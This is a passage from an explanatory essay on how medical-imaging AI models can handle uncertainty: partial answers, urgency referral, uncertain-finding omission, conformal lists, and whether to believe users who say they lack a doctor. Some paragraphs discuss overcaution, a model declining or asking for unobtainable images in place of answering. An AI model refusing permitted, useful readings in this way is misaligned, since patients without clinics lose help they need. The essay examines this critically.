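A model that is too uncertain to name one disease may still be able to give a useful answer. If its best guess on a film is 40% likely to be right, giving that guess is worth −2 on the earlier scale. It could instead list two diagnoses and the test that tells them apart. If the list includes the right diagnosis 75% of the time, and is worth 6 when it does and −5 when it doesn't, its average value is 3.25, which is better than guessing or declining.

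| Partial answer | Example | What the patient gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency only | "Go to a hospital today" | Any idea of which treatment to start |
| Findings without a diagnosis | "White area at the base of the right lung" | An explanation of what the finding means |
| Short list with the next test | "Pneumonia or tuberculosis; test the sputum" | A single answer, and time while the test runs |
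| Request for a better picture | "Photograph the film again without the glare" | Any answer until the new picture arrives |

Knowing how urgent a case is helps most when a patient is at home deciding whether to travel, and the urgency can be clear even when the diagnosis isn't. For diabetic eye disease, Hasan and colleagues suggest referring a patient whenever the highest grade on the model's list of possible grades reaches a set level. Requiring the list to be an unbroken range raised the share of severe cases with the right grade on the list from 30% to 71%, though the lists got longer. For skin conditions, however, models may judge urgency poorly, since GPT-4.1 failed to recognise most of the severe cases in the Yale photographs as severe.

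Findings without a diagnosis are useful to a clinical officer who can examine the patient and work out what a white area means, but of little use to the patient alone. The model can also leave out uncertain findings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, had a model write several reports on the same chest film and treated statements that changed between reports as doubtful. Dropping the most doubtful 20% of reports raised the factual accuracy score by 10%. Within a report, the most doubtful sentence was also the least accurate 83% of the time. If the model leaves out a sentence about a collapsed lung, the report should note the omission, or the officer may assume there is no collapse.

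A short list may do little for a patient unless it comes with a test. People in the British study of chatbots struggled to choose among a model's suggestions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that conformal lists usually included the right category of abnormal cell but often added unlikely ones, which can be distracting.

Retaking a blurred photograph of a rash takes a few seconds. Repeating an X-ray is more expensive and exposes the patient to more radiation, and no new picture will help if the disease doesn't show. A model that asks for an image the user can't provide is in effect refusing to answer.

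### Who should get an answer

The right threshold for answering depends on who else could read the image, but a chatbot can't check whether a user has access to a doctor or whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one.

The simplest policy is to believe users who say they have no specialist. In the 100-film example, using the 30% threshold for people who have a specialist loses 60 points, as does using the 50% threshold for people who don't. Because these losses are equal, believing users is the better policy if more than half of them are telling the truth. People who lie about having no doctor also mostly endanger their own health or their child's, so there is less reason for suspicion than with requests that could help someone build a weapon.

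The objection is that this favours people who know what to say. A frightened parent who types "what is this rash?" would get less help than someone who has learned to mention the nearest hospital. The model could reduce the problem by asking how soon a doctor could see the patient. It has less reason to ask what the user's profession is. Models already tell laypeople less than they tell doctors, but a patient with no doctor needs a reading just as much when they ask for it themselves. A health worker can use more technical detail, which is a reason to word the answer differently.

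Access through clinics or health ministries solves the checking problem, because the institution knows its staff and what care its patients would otherwise get. It can choose the threshold, collect the films with known diagnoses and ensure that a sputum test follows a positive reading. It may not need a developer's permission for each use, since Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that hospitals can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers. But those are often not the best models, and somebody has to maintain the computers.

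A bigger objection is that this approach leaves out people without a clinic, who may have the most to gain. Contracts and approvals can take years, and some ministries will never apply. Datta and colleagues note that clinicians and patients are already turning to ordinary chatbots to interpret medical images. If those chatbots declined to read images for users without institutional backing, many people would lose readings they get today.

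The general model could also pass the image to software tested for the task. For example, a chest film from a patient with a cough could go to a tuberculosis program, which has a known error rate and, in CAD4TB's case, has been tested in a trial. The software can read the film without identifying the user, but a clinic still has to follow up the result.

Such software covers only the diseases its makers chose, and a general model that sends a film to the wrong program may get back a confident but irrelevant answer. Accuracy measured on one kind of equipment also may not hold on another. The skin classifier that Shakir and colleagues tested caught 67% of melanomas on images like those it was trained on and 41% on smartphone photographs. When no program covers the problem, as with an unusual rash, the general model must still either answer or decline.
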